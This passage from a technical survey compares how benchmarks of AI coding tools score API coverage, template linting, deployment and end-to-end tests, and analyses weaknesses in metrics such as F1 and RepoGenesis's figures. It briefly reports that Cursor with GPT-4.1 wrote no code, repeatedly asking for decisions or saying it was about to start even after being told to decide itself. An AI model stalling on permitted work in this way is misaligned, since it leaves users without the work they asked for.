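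The single agent with DeepSeek scored 99.4 percent F1 on API coverage, but its deployed applications passed only 34.5 percent of their end-to-end tests. Mono2Sls with Sonnet had a slightly lower F1 score, 98.7 percent, and its applications passed 66.1 percent. Claude Code's F1 score was about ten points lower than either, yet its applications passed 61.2 percent. In these results, the F1 score was a poor predictor of the end-to-end pass rate.

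F1 combines two shares. Precision is the share of generated endpoints that the contract requires, and recall is the share of required endpoints that the model generated. If R is the set of required endpoints and G the set of generated ones, their harmonic mean is

F1 = 2 |G ∩ R| / (|G| + |R|)

where |G ∩ R| is the number of endpoints in both sets. Claude Code generated 19 extra endpoints across the six applications, all for login and similar purposes. If it also generated all 76 required endpoints, it had 95 in total. Its recall would be 1 and its precision 76/95 = 0.8, which gives

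F1 = 2(76) / (95 + 76) = 0.889

This matches the reported score exactly. If one required endpoint had been missing, the score would have been 0.882. Cursor's 0.884 is consistent with 20 extra endpoints and none missing. The commercial tools therefore seem to have lost their eleven or twelve points even though they left out nothing the contract required.

The extra endpoints are not clearly a mistake, either. The monoliths had their own endpoints for registering and logging in, and the prompt told Cursor and Claude Code to preserve all original API functionality. Chen and colleagues left login out of the required set because they consider it better design on AWS to let Cognito handle it. That is a reasonable view, since developers then have less security code to maintain. But Mono2Sls removes the old login endpoints, so a program that calls `/login` would stop working after the migration.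 A tool still gets a higher F1 score for removing these endpoints than for keeping them.

The F1 score also doesn't show whether a system added endpoints or missed them. Mono2Sls with Sonnet scored 0.987, which could mean two extra endpoints (152/154) or one extra and one missing (150/152). Users of the old API would notice only the missing one. The DeepSeek single agent's score, 0.9935 to four decimal places, is consistent with all 76 required endpoints plus one extra. If so, it covered the contract as well as Claude Code did, although their F1 scores are ten points apart.

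An endpoint also doesn't have to work to count towards F1. The ablation's bookstore scored 1.000, although a missing environment variable kept it from deploying successfully. The ablation's shopping cart also scored 1.000 and did deploy, but it passed only 3 of 15 tests.

The 34.5 and 61.2 percent pass rates cover different sets of applications, because the single agent's rate excludes the three that did not deploy. Counting those as failures would lower its rate further. A fairer comparison uses only the applications that the single agent deployed. With DeepSeek, it deployed the shopping cart, the bookstore and the airline system and passed 19 of their 55 tests, while Mono2Sls with the same model passed 32 and Claude Code passed 31. With Sonnet, it deployed the to-do list, the coffee shop and the airline system and passed 21 of their 61 tests, while Mono2Sls passed 44 and Claude Code passed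 58.

Claude Code did much better than a single agent using the same Sonnet model, which is odd because the single agent also had an analysis of the source code and notes on AWS. Chen and colleagues attribute the single agents' low pass rates to faults in business logic, database access and coordination between functions. Login problems may explain part of the gap. The researchers found that single agents often mixed two designs, for example by setting up Cognito but keeping the old table of users, or by leaving out the setting that makes API Gateway check a user's login. One such fault could fail every test that needs a logged-in user, even if the rest of the code is correct. Claude Code avoided this risk by keeping the monolith's login. Expert fixes may also have helped Claude Code, since the single agents got none for deployment failures.

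### REST-shape drift

In the ablation, by contrast, F1 fell to 0.915 because some required endpoints were missing, at least under their original methods and paths. Without the list of endpoints from the code analysis, the agents had to work out the API while rewriting the code, and they sometimes rearranged the API. Chen and colleagues call this REST-shape drift, after REST, a common style of organising web APIs around resources such as customers and bookings.

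The airline system's API changed the most. Its path `/customers/{id}/bookings` became `/bookings/customer/{id}`, and some requests that change a booking's state went from POST to PUT. A program that still sends a POST request to one of these endpoints receives HTTP status 405 (Method Not Allowed). The migration also shortened some of the e-commerce application's paths.

Each drifted endpoint lowers F1 twice, because the required endpoint is missing and the generated one is extra. The airline system has 14 required endpoints and an F1 of 0.714. That fits 14 generated endpoints of which 10 match, because 2(10)/(14 + 14) = 0.714. Four extra endpoints with none missing would have given 0.875.

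In a migration, drift breaks the programs that already use the old paths, even if the code behind `/bookings/customer/{id}` works. F1 is the same whether an endpoint moved or disappeared while an unrelated endpoint was added, and an end-to-end test that calls the old path would fail in both cases. The ablation's airline system did not deploy, so there are no test results for the code behind its new paths.

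On the three applications that the ablation did deploy, it passed 23 of 60 tests, against 37 for the full system with the same model. Chen and colleagues conclude that the code analysis and the planning agent together add 23.4 percentage points. They removed both at once, so the ablation does not show how much each contributes. The single agents had the code analysis but no separate planning agent, and their F1 scores for API coverage were still at least 0.974, so a list of the original endpoints was apparently enough to prevent most of the drift.

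### How far the differences can be trusted

The study covers six applications, and each system migrated each application only once. Mono2Sls with Sonnet passed six more tests than Claude Code, but this small difference hides much larger ones in both directions:

| Application | Mono2Sls, Sonnet | Claude Code | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| To-do list | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Shopping cart | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Bookstore | 15 | 5 | 16 |
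| Coffee shop | 16 | 21 | 21 |
| Airline booking | 12 | 21 | 24 |
| E-commerce | 16 | 6 | 29 |

Each system did better on two applications, and they tied on the other two. A second run could easily reverse the order. Chen and colleagues expect less variation between runs than in more open-ended tasks, because the code analysis always gives the same result, but they acknowledge that only repeated runs could confirm this.

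The systems also weren't tested under the same conditions. Experts fixed validation and deployment failures only for the commercial tools, on the reasoning that people use such tools with a developer at hand. Mono2Sls received no expert fixes, but it had the code analysis, the AWS notes and its own round of checks. Claude Code's 61.2 percent therefore reflects what a developer might have after some repairs, while Mono2Sls scored 66.1 percent without them. Newer models may well score higher, but cfn-lint would still check only the CloudFormation templates.

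No system passed more than 5 of the shopping cart's 15 tests, even those that covered all of its endpoints. Stateful sessions, in which a server remembers a visitor from one request to the next, could explain the low scores. A shopping cart is likely to use them, and Chen and colleagues mention that Mono2Sls does not fully handle them. But a few wrong tests that expert review missed would produce the same pattern. Running the 15 tests on the original monolith would help to settle this, since it should pass all of them. Chen and colleagues describe end-to-end checks of the monoliths against the original serverless applications, but report no monolith scores on the final tests.

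The 121 tests also leave out background work, such as processing an order after the customer has received a confirmation. The DeepSeek version of Mono2Sls created 11 functions for such work and the Sonnet version only two, yet their scores on the 121 tests differ by two tests. In two of the four applications with background work, the Sonnet version set up functions that send messages but not all the functions that should receive them. A core test may still pass if it checks only the immediate response. The six separate tests of background work are more informative, and the Sonnet version passed 67 percent of them. Some failed because an earlier step, such as payment in the airline system, had failed. Others failed because the messages had the wrong format or the code lacked the identifiers needed to detect repeated messages.

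## Linting, building and deploying

In Mono2Sls, nine applications had templates that passed the linter but did not deploy. A linter only reads the project's files, whereas a deployment also depends on things outside them, such as the limits of an AWS account.

### What each tool reads

A linter parses the text of a source file into a syntax tree, applies a list of rules to the tree, and returns messages, usually with a line number, a rule name and a severity. Some rules look for errors, such as an undefined variable. Others enforce style, such as the spacing inside brackets, which doesn't affect whether the program runs.

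A type checker usually reads all of a project's source files and type information about the libraries they use. It works out what type of value each expression can have, such as a number or a string, and reports where types don't match. For example, if one file defines `delete_item(number: int)` and another calls `delete_item("2")`, it reports the call. But type declarations are optional in Python, and data from a request usually has no declared type, so a type checker would accept `request.json["text"]` even if the web page sends `title`.

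A template validator compares an infrastructure template with a schema, which lists the properties that each kind of resource can have, their types, and which of them are required. It returns unknown properties, wrong types and missing values. The linter cfn-lint does this for CloudFormation, the AWS service that creates resources from templates. (SAM templates are an extension of CloudFormation's format.)

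These invented fragments for the to-do service each have an error that a tool can find in a single file:

```python
def create()
    return store.add(request.json["text"]), 201
```

```yaml
Reminders:
  Type: AWS::SQS::Queue
  Properties:
    QueueTitle: reminders
```

The Python function lacks a colon, so the file does not parse. The template declares a message queue with the property `QueueTitle`, but the schema for queues has only `QueueName`.

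The next error involves two files:

```python
# app.py
def lambda_handler(event, context):
    ...
```

```yaml
# template.yaml
Handler: app.handler
```

The template makes Lambda call a function named `handler` in `app.py`, but the function there is named `lambda_handler`. Either name is allowed, so a tool that reads one file at a time accepts both files. AWS creates the function without an error, but every call to it fails.

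Reading the whole project would not reveal the last error:

```yaml
Attachments:
  Type: AWS::S3::Bucket
  Properties:
    BucketName: todo-attachments
```

The name of a bucket in S3, AWS's file storage, must normally be unique among all AWS customers. If somebody else already has a bucket called `todo-attachments`, AWS rejects the request even though nothing is wrong with the template. Quotas cause similar failures, because whether a template exceeds a limit depends on what the account already contains. A tool can find some permission errors by comparing the calls in the code with the permissions in the template, but a company can also forbid certain actions in all of its accounts, and that rule is not in the project. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan et al., 2025) gives the example of a template that names an outdated machine image (the disk copy from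 which a virtual server starts). The template passes the linter but fails when the cloud provider tries to create the server.

### Checks that compare files

Chen and colleagues gave the fourth agent in Mono2Sls 11 checks that can find errors like a wrong handler name. Some compare the template with the code. Every function needs a code folder, and the handler names, environment variables, permissions and layers have to match. Others compare both with the first agent's plan, including each endpoint's path, method and login rule. The agent also checks that the sender and receiver of each message can use the same queue, and that the dependency files list the right libraries. It fixes the mismatches all at once and runs cfn-lint again.

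An ordinary program could do part of this work. It can easily check whether `app.py` contains a function called `handler`. Environment variables are harder to check because code can build their names at run time, as in `os.environ[kind + "_TABLE"]`. A language model can often work out the resulting names, but it may miss one, and the result may differ between runs.

The 11 checks probably helped the full Mono2Sls system deploy more applications than the single agents did. But the single agents also lacked separate planning and coding stages, so the study does not show how many failures the checks prevented.

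These checks show only that the files agree with each other. If the plan for the to-do service omits the login requirement for `DELETE /todos/{id}`, and the code and template follow the plan, all 11 checks pass even though anyone can delete any user's items. The checks also don't cover the logic inside a function, and about a third of the end-to-end tests failed on applications that had gone through all the checks.

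### How many valid templates deploy

Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between valid and deployable templates on a larger scale. Their benchmark, DPIaC-Eval, has 153 tasks, which each require a CloudFormation template and together use 58 AWS services. The researchers run each template through yamllint, which checks YAML formatting, and then through cfn-lint. If it passes both, they deploy it in an AWS account with no existing resources.

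Six models from 2024 and early 2025 passed all three stages on the first attempt in only 20.8 to 30.2 percent of tasks. Of the templates that passed both linters, 42.7 percent failed to deploy. Newer models write better templates, but the gap between linting and deploying remains, since the nine failures in Mono2Sls came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

Templates written by people had similar problems. To build the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues collected templates from AWS's documentation and GitHub, and 850 were short enough to use. Only 465 passed cfn-lint, and deployment tests cut that number to 200. Common causes of failure included missing parameter values, outdated references, and references to resources that another template creates. Many of the failed templates presumably worked in the accounts they were written for, so a failure in an empty account does not prove that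 a template is bad.

The same is true of some generated templates. The most common error was a parameter without a value, at 14.7 percent of the total. If a task requires e-mail notifications but gives no address, a model may declare the address as a parameter for the user to fill in, which seems sensible. The test supplied no value, so the deployment failed.

Some of the other errors were matters of style. Spaces inside brackets, as in `[ 0, 1 ]`, which yamllint rejected, made up 2.9 percent of all errors. Another 3.1 percent were uses of a text-substitution function with nothing to substitute, which cfn-lint flagged. CloudFormation accepts both, but the researchers deployed only templates that passed the linters. OpenAI's o3-mini made three quarters of the spacing errors, so its first-attempt score of 20.8 percent, the lowest of the six models, may be too low.

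A template can also deploy without providing what the user asked for. An expert listed the required resources and settings for 51 of the tasks, and on average only 25.2 percent of the models' final templates had all of them.

Most benchmarks of infrastructure code stop before deployment. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) compares several of them, and the checking tools it lists, such as cfn-lint and the security scanner Checkov, all inspect files. One reason may be the work of cleaning up after a failed deployment. Many benchmarks use Terraform, a tool that creates resources on many clouds. When a Terraform deployment fails halfway, the resources it already created stay in the account until somebody removes them. CloudFormation can undo the whole attempt, which is why Zhang and colleagues chose it.

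The best-known Terraform benchmark is IaC-Eval (2024), which checks a template's syntax and whether the template matches the intent of the task. According to *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025), GPT-4 passed only 19.36 percent of the tasks. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) updated the benchmark to 186 tasks and split the result into three stages. First, `terraform validate` compares the template with the schema. Then `terraform plan` works out which resources Terraform would create, and it fails if the template refers to something that does not exist. Finally, Open Policy Agent compares the plan with rules written for the task, for example that it must contain a certain kind of database.

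| Model | Failed validation | Failed planning | Failed the task's rules | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 14 | 28 | 116 (62.4%) |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 15 | 18 | 77 (41.4%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 144 | 7 | 9 | 26 (14.0%) |

GPT-5.4 wrote a valid template for 84.9 percent of the tasks, but its pass rate was over 20 points lower. Templates were checked against the task's rules only after passing validation and planning. GPT-5.4, the stronger model, broke the rules more often than GPT-4o because far more of its templates reached that check. The failure rate at that check was 19 percent for both models, with 28 of 144 templates failing for GPT-5.4 and 18 of 95 for GPT-4o. A system that makes fewer early mistakes has more chances to make late ones, an effect Jouini calls failure promotion.

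The benchmark itself caused some of the failures. In another experiment, GPT-4o could look up documentation and had three more attempts after an error. Fourteen templates still failed, only on the rules, and none of them is clear evidence of a mistake by the model. GPT-4o passed 11 of these tasks once Jouini showed it the rules, which required particular labels, such as "example" for a storage bucket, that the task didn't mention. Of the other three tasks, two had rules that contradicted themselves and one had a rule that checked for a value in the wrong place.

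Planning had a similar problem. Four tasks failed at this step under every method that allowed only one attempt, because their templates compute a checksum of a zip file containing the function's code and the test didn't supply that file. In a real project, the file would be alongside the template.

### The steps of a deployment test

A deployment test starts with a clean environment, such as a new container or an empty cloud account, because anything left over from earlier work can change the result. If Flask, the Python web framework, is already installed, a to-do service that doesn't list it as a dependency will run anyway. Leftovers can also make a working service fail. A web server often starts several worker processes, and if one keeps running after a test, it may occupy the port that the next service needs. Peng and colleagues therefore stop the entire group of processes after each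 test.

Next, the test installs the dependencies the project lists and builds the application, which for a web page often means bundling the scripts into a few files. Missing libraries and wrong version numbers usually show up here. Provisioning then creates the resources the application needs, such as database tables, queues and permissions. On a cloud platform, this step can fail because a bucket name is already taken or a quota has been exceeded.

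The test then runs the start command. Some programs build without errors but crash at this point. Peng and colleagues describe an example in Javalin, a Java web framework that changed its notation for path parameters from `:id` to `{id}` in version 4. Models often use the old notation. The compiler accepts it because a path is just a string, but the program crashes when it registers the path with the framework.

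A process that has started may still need time before it can respond to requests. The simplest approach is to wait for a fixed time. A readiness check instead sends requests until one succeeds or a time limit passes. The choice of endpoint matters, because if the check requests one that always returns "OK", the to-do service will pass even when its database is missing.

The first real request, such as `POST /todos`, tests more because it needs the handler, settings, permissions and database all at once. If it fails, the tester should find out whether every request fails or only this one. A wrong handler name is a deployment fault, but an error that occurs only when an item's text is empty is an ordinary bug, and counting it against deployment would mix two measurements.

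### Three definitions of success

RepoGenesis, Mono2Sls and Vibe Code Bench stop at different points in this sequence.

| Study | What the evaluators run | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| RepoGenesis | The script `start.sh`, in a new environment | The dependencies install, the application initialises and the server starts without errors |
| Mono2Sls | `sam build` and `sam deploy`, on AWS | AWS creates every resource, and the functions answer calls without systematic failures |
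| Vibe Code Bench | Docker Compose, which starts a group of containers from one file | The application starts and becomes reachable |

Suppose a developer packages the to-do application, which has a web page, a server and a database, in all three ways. The server doesn't look up its database address until the first request arrives, and then it looks under the wrong name. The server starts without errors, so the application meets the RepoGenesis definition. The web page loads, so it probably also meets the Vibe Code Bench definition. It fails the Mono2Sls definition because every request for data returns an error.

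If the developer fixes the address but chooses a bucket name that somebody else owns, the application fails under Mono2Sls because AWS can't create the bucket. The versions for RepoGenesis and Vibe Code Bench both pass if they store their files locally. A third fault affects only one of those two results. A server that listens on 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from inside its own container, so it can start without errors, as RepoGenesis requires, but fails Vibe Code Bench's requirement that it be reachable from outside.

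A deployment rate of 95 percent in one study may therefore be a weaker result than 80 percent in another. A high rate is also weak evidence of correct behaviour when the definition of deployment doesn't require the software to handle a real request. In RepoGenesis, all the Java services generated by Copilot with GPT-5 mini started, but they scored 4.57 percent for correct behaviour.

### When the test conditions fail working software

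Evaluators who test hundreds of applications cannot work out how to start each one individually, so they prescribe a standard way. Tran and colleagues require React for the web page, the database platform Supabase, a Docker Compose file, a particular name for the main service, and a port number read from a settings file. They tried allowing more variety and found the applications too different to evaluate consistently.

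An application can break one of these rules and still work. If its main service is called `web` instead of the prescribed name, a developer could start it quickly, but an automated test may not find it. The application would then fail every user task in Vibe Code Bench. This seems fair because following instructions is part of the job, and the prompt contains a detailed explanation of the rules, a sample Compose file and an instruction to try the start command before submitting. Every application from the top five models started, while 14.0 percent of those from the bottom five did not.

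It is less fair when the model cannot know the condition. Peng and colleagues run Python services on version 3.9, which their published system prompt does not mention. This line is valid from version 3.10 onwards:

```python
def show(owner: str | None = None):
```

It normally raises an error on Python 3.9 as soon as the file loads, so the service never starts. Python's developers stopped supporting 3.9 in October 2025, and there is little reason for generated code to target it. The problem can't have been widespread for Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which deployed more than 95 percent of its Python services, but it might have caused some failures elsewhere.

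Ports can cause the same trouble. For Python, the prompt for commercial tools specifies "a common port". Flask uses 5000 by default, and Uvicorn, a server that often runs Python services, uses 8000. Both are common, so unless the requirements document gives a port, a model can't determine which one the tests will use.

Time limits also favour some applications over others. RepoGenesis waits ten seconds after running the start script before it begins testing, while Vibe Code Bench allows an application up to 180 seconds to start. A service that needs 20 seconds would start in time for Vibe Code Bench but miss at least the first tests in RepoGenesis. Peng and colleagues also built a coding agent that allows Java services 30 seconds because they start more slowly, but the benchmark itself gives them the same ten seconds as Python services.

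Evaluators can estimate how much such conditions matter by manually starting a sample of failed applications. If many run after someone changes a port number, the deployment rate mostly measures how well models follow the packaging rules.

### Who may repair a failed deployment

Evaluators can't test an application that doesn't start. RepoGenesis and Vibe Code Bench count this as a failure and give no credit for code that might otherwise have worked. This policy is right for estimating what a customer without technical knowledge would receive.

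Other studies return the error to the model. Zhang and colleagues did so for up to six rounds at each stage. Within 15 attempts, Claude 3.5's success rate rose from 30.2 to 95.5 percent, and GPT-4o's from 22.7 to 55.2 percent. The two models were less than eight points apart on the first attempt, so a ranking based on first attempts would not have shown most of the difference between them. In practice, a coding agent with access to a cloud account can normally see its errors and try again.

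In a further experiment, a cloud engineer gave the models explicit corrections, such as adding a certain address range to a network, and all six then passed more than 90 percent of the tasks within 25 attempts. But the engineer had the benchmark's reference templates, so the final scores reflect both what the models could do and how well they could copy a correction.

In Mono2Sls, experts repaired the commercial tools' applications themselves. Expert repair lets a study test the behaviour of code that would otherwise never run, but it needs a limit. Correcting a folder name in the template doesn't change how the application behaves, but an expert who rewrites the login code to get the application running has written part of what the tests will measure. A study can guard against this by allowing only changes to configuration files and publishing each change. It can also report the deployment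 rate before and after the repairs.

### What linters are good for

Running a linter first avoids deployments that are certain to fail. A linter typically takes seconds, needs no cloud account, leaves nothing to clean up and reports the line with the error. A failed deployment may take many minutes, cost money and end in a message about a resource only indirectly related to the mistake.

Automated checks are most useful while the model is still writing. The agents in Mono2Sls save files through a tool that checks the syntax of Python, JSON and YAML, which catches errors such as a missing colon before another agent builds on the file. In Jouini's experiments, the model received errors from all three stages, and the largest gains were in validation. With up to three retries, GPT-4o's invalid templates fell from 27 to 8, and the small Qwen model's fell from 66 to 43.

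Models succeeded more often when the feedback was more detailed. When Zhang and colleagues told the models only which stage had failed, success rates rose by 4.6 to 17.6 points. Passing on the full error messages added another 28.1 to 51.0 points. Keeping the earlier conversation also helped. Without it, models often reintroduced errors they had already fixed, and Claude 3.5 needed an average of 5.41 attempts to produce a template that deployed, compared with 4.55 when the conversation was kept.

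But an error message may not contain the solution. When a template uses a property that doesn't exist, the validator reports the property as unexpected but often doesn't give the correct one. A model that has never learned the right name can only keep guessing. Invented properties caused 27 of the 69 failures that remained after the Qwen model's retries.

Using a linter as feedback also makes it less useful as a score. In Mono2Sls, every system that could run cfn-lint had a perfect validation pass rate, whether all of its applications deployed or only half of them.

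## API coverage and what it counts

An application can deploy without having everything its contract requires. API coverage measures how much of the contract is there. If R is the set of required endpoints and G the set of generated ones, coverage is the recall over the required endpoints:

API coverage = |G ∩ R| / |R|

Chen and colleagues used F1 for Mono2Sls. F1 also includes precision, |G ∩ R| / |G|, so it falls when a model adds endpoints that aren't in the contract.

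Suppose the contract for the to-do service requires five endpoints: `POST /todos`, `GET /todos`, and GET, PATCH and DELETE for `/todos/{id}`. A model generates all of them except PATCH and adds `GET /health` and `POST /login`. Coverage is 4/5 = 0.80, precision is 4/6 = 0.67, and F1 is 2(4)/(6 + 5) = 0.73. Removing the two extra endpoints would raise F1 to 2(4)/(4 + 5) = 0.89, but coverage would stay at 0.80 because PATCH would still be missing.

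An evaluator also needs a rule for when two endpoints are the same. *OOPS* (2026), which uses language models to write API specifications, requires the same method and the same path after normalising the parameters, so `/todos/{id}` matches `/todos/{number}`. It scores request parameters separately, by name, type and location, so a server that expects `title` where the contract has `text` would get the endpoint right but the parameter wrong. Most coverage scores include only the endpoint.

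With several applications, the overall coverage rate depends on how the evaluator averages. Suppose one service has both of its required endpoints and another has 9 of 18. Averaging the two coverage rates gives 75 percent, but pooling the endpoints gives 11 of 20, or 55 percent.

### How to tell whether an endpoint is present

The cheapest method is to search the source code for the route, for example for `@app.get("/todos")`. This works even if the program doesn't run.

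Another method is to start the service and get a list of its routes. FastAPI, a Python framework, publishes an OpenAPI document of its own routes while the service runs. A Java library called springdoc-openapi does much the same for Spring Boot. Corradini, Shin and Bianculli's *Automated REST API Black-box Test Generation in Practice* describes SES, a satellite company that uses springdoc-openapi for one service with 93 endpoints. SES developers write the specifications of four other services by hand. A handwritten specification shows only what its author believed the service offers, and SES wanted testing tools that would also find differences between the specification and the actual service.

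The evaluator can also send a request and check the response. *ScarfBench* (2026), a benchmark for moving Java applications from one framework to another, classifies failures by the response. Status 404 suggests that the endpoint is missing, a status in the 500s suggests that it exists but crashes, and a normal response may still have the wrong content. But status codes can mislead. An endpoint that exists should still return 404 for `GET /todos/7` if there is no item 7, and Corradini and colleagues found developers returning 500 where 404 would have been correct. A request may also fail because the evaluator has no login or sent an invalid value.

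Consider an endpoint that always returns an empty list:

```python
@app.get("/todos")
def show():
    return []
```

A source search finds the route, and a running service lists it. A request gets status 200 and a valid JSON list, which is even the right answer for a new user. All three methods count the endpoint as present. To detect the fault, a test has to add an item first and then look for it. The methods do disagree about some other faults:

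| State of the to-do service | Source search | List of routes | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| `GET /todos` always returns an empty list | present | present | present |
| `GET /todos` crashes whenever someone calls it | present | present | present, but with status 500 |
| The main program never loads the file with the route | present | absent | absent |
| The service does not start | present | no result | no result |
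| The service works, but the code assembles the path from two parts | possibly absent | present | present |

Real generated applications have milder versions of the empty list. *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark of business applications, has a failure category for systems that start, expose their endpoints and handle simple requests but have incomplete business logic.

### RepoGenesis

RepoGenesis is a useful case because it reports coverage, deployment and test results for many systems. Peng and colleagues collected 106 repositories, 60 in Python and 46 in Java, with 1,258 endpoints and 2,335 tests. Some are existing GitHub projects. For the others, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference implementation under expert supervision. The evaluation uses 30 of the repositories (22 Python and 8 Java), and the researchers drew training data for their own small model from the rest.

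The black-box tests send requests to the service and check the responses without using its code. Three models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) reviewed each test and scored it from 0 to 10. If all three scores were within 3 points of each other, the test was accepted when its highest score was at least 7 and otherwise sent back for revision, up to five times. If the scores differed by more, one of two human experts decided. This rule is lenient, because a test passes with scores of 7, 4 and 4.

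The number of tests also varies a lot. The small project SimpleFastPyAPI has five endpoints but only two tests, while a user management service has eight endpoints and 69 tests. A model could pass SimpleFastPyAPI's two tests without implementing all five endpoints, unless each test sends several requests.

These are some of the Python results. Antigravity is a coding tool from Google.

| System and model | API coverage | Deployment | Pass@1 |
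|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.91% | 68.18% | 22.15% |
| MetaGPT, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.04% | 13.00% | 2.85% |
| Copilot, GPT-5 mini | 70.43% | 90.91% | 1.25% |
| Antigravity, Gemini 3 Pro | 70.43% | 0.00% | 5.70% |
| Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.57% | 95.45% | 23.67% |
| Antigravity, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.00% | 13.64% | 19.17% |

MetaGPT's low Pass@1 fits its low deployment rate, but deployment doesn't fully explain low pass rates. Copilot deployed more than 90 percent of its services with either model, and its coverage was only slightly higher with GPT-5 mini than with Claude. Yet its Pass@1 was 23.67 percent with Claude and 1.25 percent with GPT-5 mini.

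Peng and colleagues link the low pass rates to weaknesses in architecture, dependency management and consistency between files. Searching the source code for routes would miss most of these faults, because a route can be present but incompatible with the file it relies on.

A repository that passed every test may still have a serious fault. The study's main success is a data service that Copilot built with Claude, which handles paging, sorting and two kinds of search. It stores its data in an in-memory Python dictionary, so it would lose everything on a restart, as the to-do service would. The requirements may not have asked for permanent storage, but if they did, no test checked for it.

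### What the coverage scores contain

The text of the RepoGenesis paper defines API coverage as the percentage of endpoints implemented "with correct functionality". On Peng and colleagues' project page, the metric covers only whether the required endpoints are present. The paper's appendix describes the actual calculation, in which a program uses text patterns to extract the required endpoints from the requirements document, then searches the source code for each method's routing signature and for the path. The software doesn't have to deploy, and the program doesn't check what the endpoints do, so an endpoint that always returns an empty list would count in full.

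The published percentages also don't fit the published formula, which averages the coverage of each repository. For the commercial tools, every Python score equals a whole number of endpoints divided by 115, which is what pooling the endpoints from all the repositories would give. Copilot with Claude has 80 of 115, and Cursor has 85. But elsewhere the paper lists endpoint counts for the same 22 repositories, and these add up to 153. Perhaps the text patterns missed some required endpoints, since they have to handle several document styles, including lists of features such as "User Login" that give no path.

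The search of the generated code can miss endpoints too. FastAPI lets a developer set the prefix `/todos` once and then write `@router.post("/")`, so the full path never appears next to the method. Django, another Python framework, normally keeps its paths in a separate file. The appendix's example signatures cover Flask, FastAPI, Spring Boot and Express but not Django, which some of the repositories use. The search could also overcount, for instance by matching a commented-out route.

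Such errors might explain why the scores are so similar. With Copilot, four models had between 66.96 and 71.30 percent coverage on Python, and no system exceeded 73.91 percent. It would be surprising if Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out 30 percent of the documented endpoints. A limit in the measurement seems at least as likely, in which case a score of 70 percent may be close to full coverage.

### A pass rate above the deployment rate

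Antigravity with Claude has a Pass@1 of 19.17 percent on Python but a deployment rate of 13.64 percent. By the stated definitions, Pass@1 can't exceed the deployment rate over the same runs, because a repository passes only if it passes all its tests, and a service that hasn't started can't pass any. With Gemini 3 Pro, none of Antigravity's Python services deployed, but its reported Pass@1 is 5.70 percent.

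One possible explanation is that Pass@1 averages individual tests, as the Java scores already suggested. The scores for the six easy Python repositories also suggest this. Except for Claude Sonnet 4.5's, they are all multiples of 1/56 (3.57, 5.36 and 7.14 percent, for example), which all-or-nothing results for six repositories would not produce. If the study pools tests, three deployed services with many tests could contribute more than their share of 3 in 22. But no averaging method can produce 5.70 percent from zero deployed services.

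The two measures may also come from different runs. The paper reports averaging all results over five runs and generating ten samples per task for Pass@1. Yet it counts 264 Python deployments for the twelve combinations of commercial tool and model, or one per repository for each combination. A single unlucky run could then produce a low deployment rate.

Copilot's Pass@1 with Claude is about a quarter of its deployment rate. If the ratio were similar for Antigravity with Claude, about 77 percent of its services would have to start to give its Pass@1 of 19.17 percent, and a run in which only 3 of 22 started would be practically impossible by chance.

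The deployment check may instead have rejected services that worked. The project page also requires a health check endpoint to respond, a condition the paper doesn't mention. A service without such an endpoint could run, pass its tests and still count as not deployed. This would fit Antigravity's other results. Its Pass@1 with Claude is close to Cursor's, and half of its Java services deployed, so its Python deployment rate looks like the outlier. However, the health check requirement doesn't explain why Copilot's services passed so often with the same model, and nothing in the paper establishes whether the check rejected working services.

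Subtracting one column from another therefore doesn't reliably show how many services start but misbehave. MetaGPT's deployment rate is also doubtful, because 13.00 percent of 22 repositories doesn't give a whole number of services over one, five or ten runs. Copilot's results with GPT-5 mini are more reliable, because an overly strict check can't explain a deployment rate above 90 percent, and a Pass@1 of 1.25 percent is very low whether it counts tests or repositories.

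### Newer models

The strongest models tested in *RepoGenesis* date from 2025, and the July 2026 conference version (Peng and colleagues) has the same headline figures. *BackendForge* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar test of newer models, with 56 backend services and 2,345 endpoints in total. It gives the model a written specification and an OpenAPI contract, then evaluates the deployed service only by its responses to requests, without computing a coverage score.

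Guo and colleagues' original 7,250 tests include 2,636 on what they call the API surface. They then added 640 tests on matters such as access rights, input validation and stored data, and none on the API surface. With the added tests, the number of services that passed everything, out of 56, fell from 31 to 16 for GPT-5.5 and from 33 to 10 for Claude Opus 4.7. The 15 GPT-5.5 services that dropped out had already passed all the API surface tests, so they would presumably have had full or nearly full API coverage despite failing at least one new test.

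The study found that missing endpoints were not the main cause of failure for the other models either. This is partly because an OpenAPI file lists every endpoint in a fixed format, so a model can work through them one by one. Models might leave out more endpoints if the description were vaguer.

### What coverage is good for

API coverage is most informative when no services deploy. In RepoGenesis, neither Cursor with GPT-4.1 nor Antigravity with Gemini 3 Pro produced a Python service that deployed, but coverage was 0 percent for Cursor and 70.43 percent for Antigravity. Cursor had written no files. Its replies were requests for decisions or statements that it was about to start, even though the researchers answered each request by telling it to decide for itself. Antigravity had written code for 81 of the 115 endpoints, and its services may have needed only a repair to the start script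 or the dependencies.

Coverage also helps to interpret failed tests. In *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), a coding agent rebuilt an existing application with 64 API routes. The new version passed all 20 visible tests but none of the 12 held-out ones. All 12 failures came from missing code. Six tests needed a route that the agent had never built, and six needed an HTTP method that it had left out of an existing file. Without this breakdown, the score would suggest that the agent had fitted its code to the visible tests. The study reports no logic errors among these failures, but there was no code in which to find them, so the result is little evidence of how good the missing endpoints would have been.

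A list of the missing endpoints is more useful than a coverage percentage for judging whether software works end to end. If a to-do API has five endpoints, a service missing only `POST /todos` and one missing only `DELETE /todos/{id}` both have 80 percent coverage, but the first is unusable because it can't add items.

### Operation coverage

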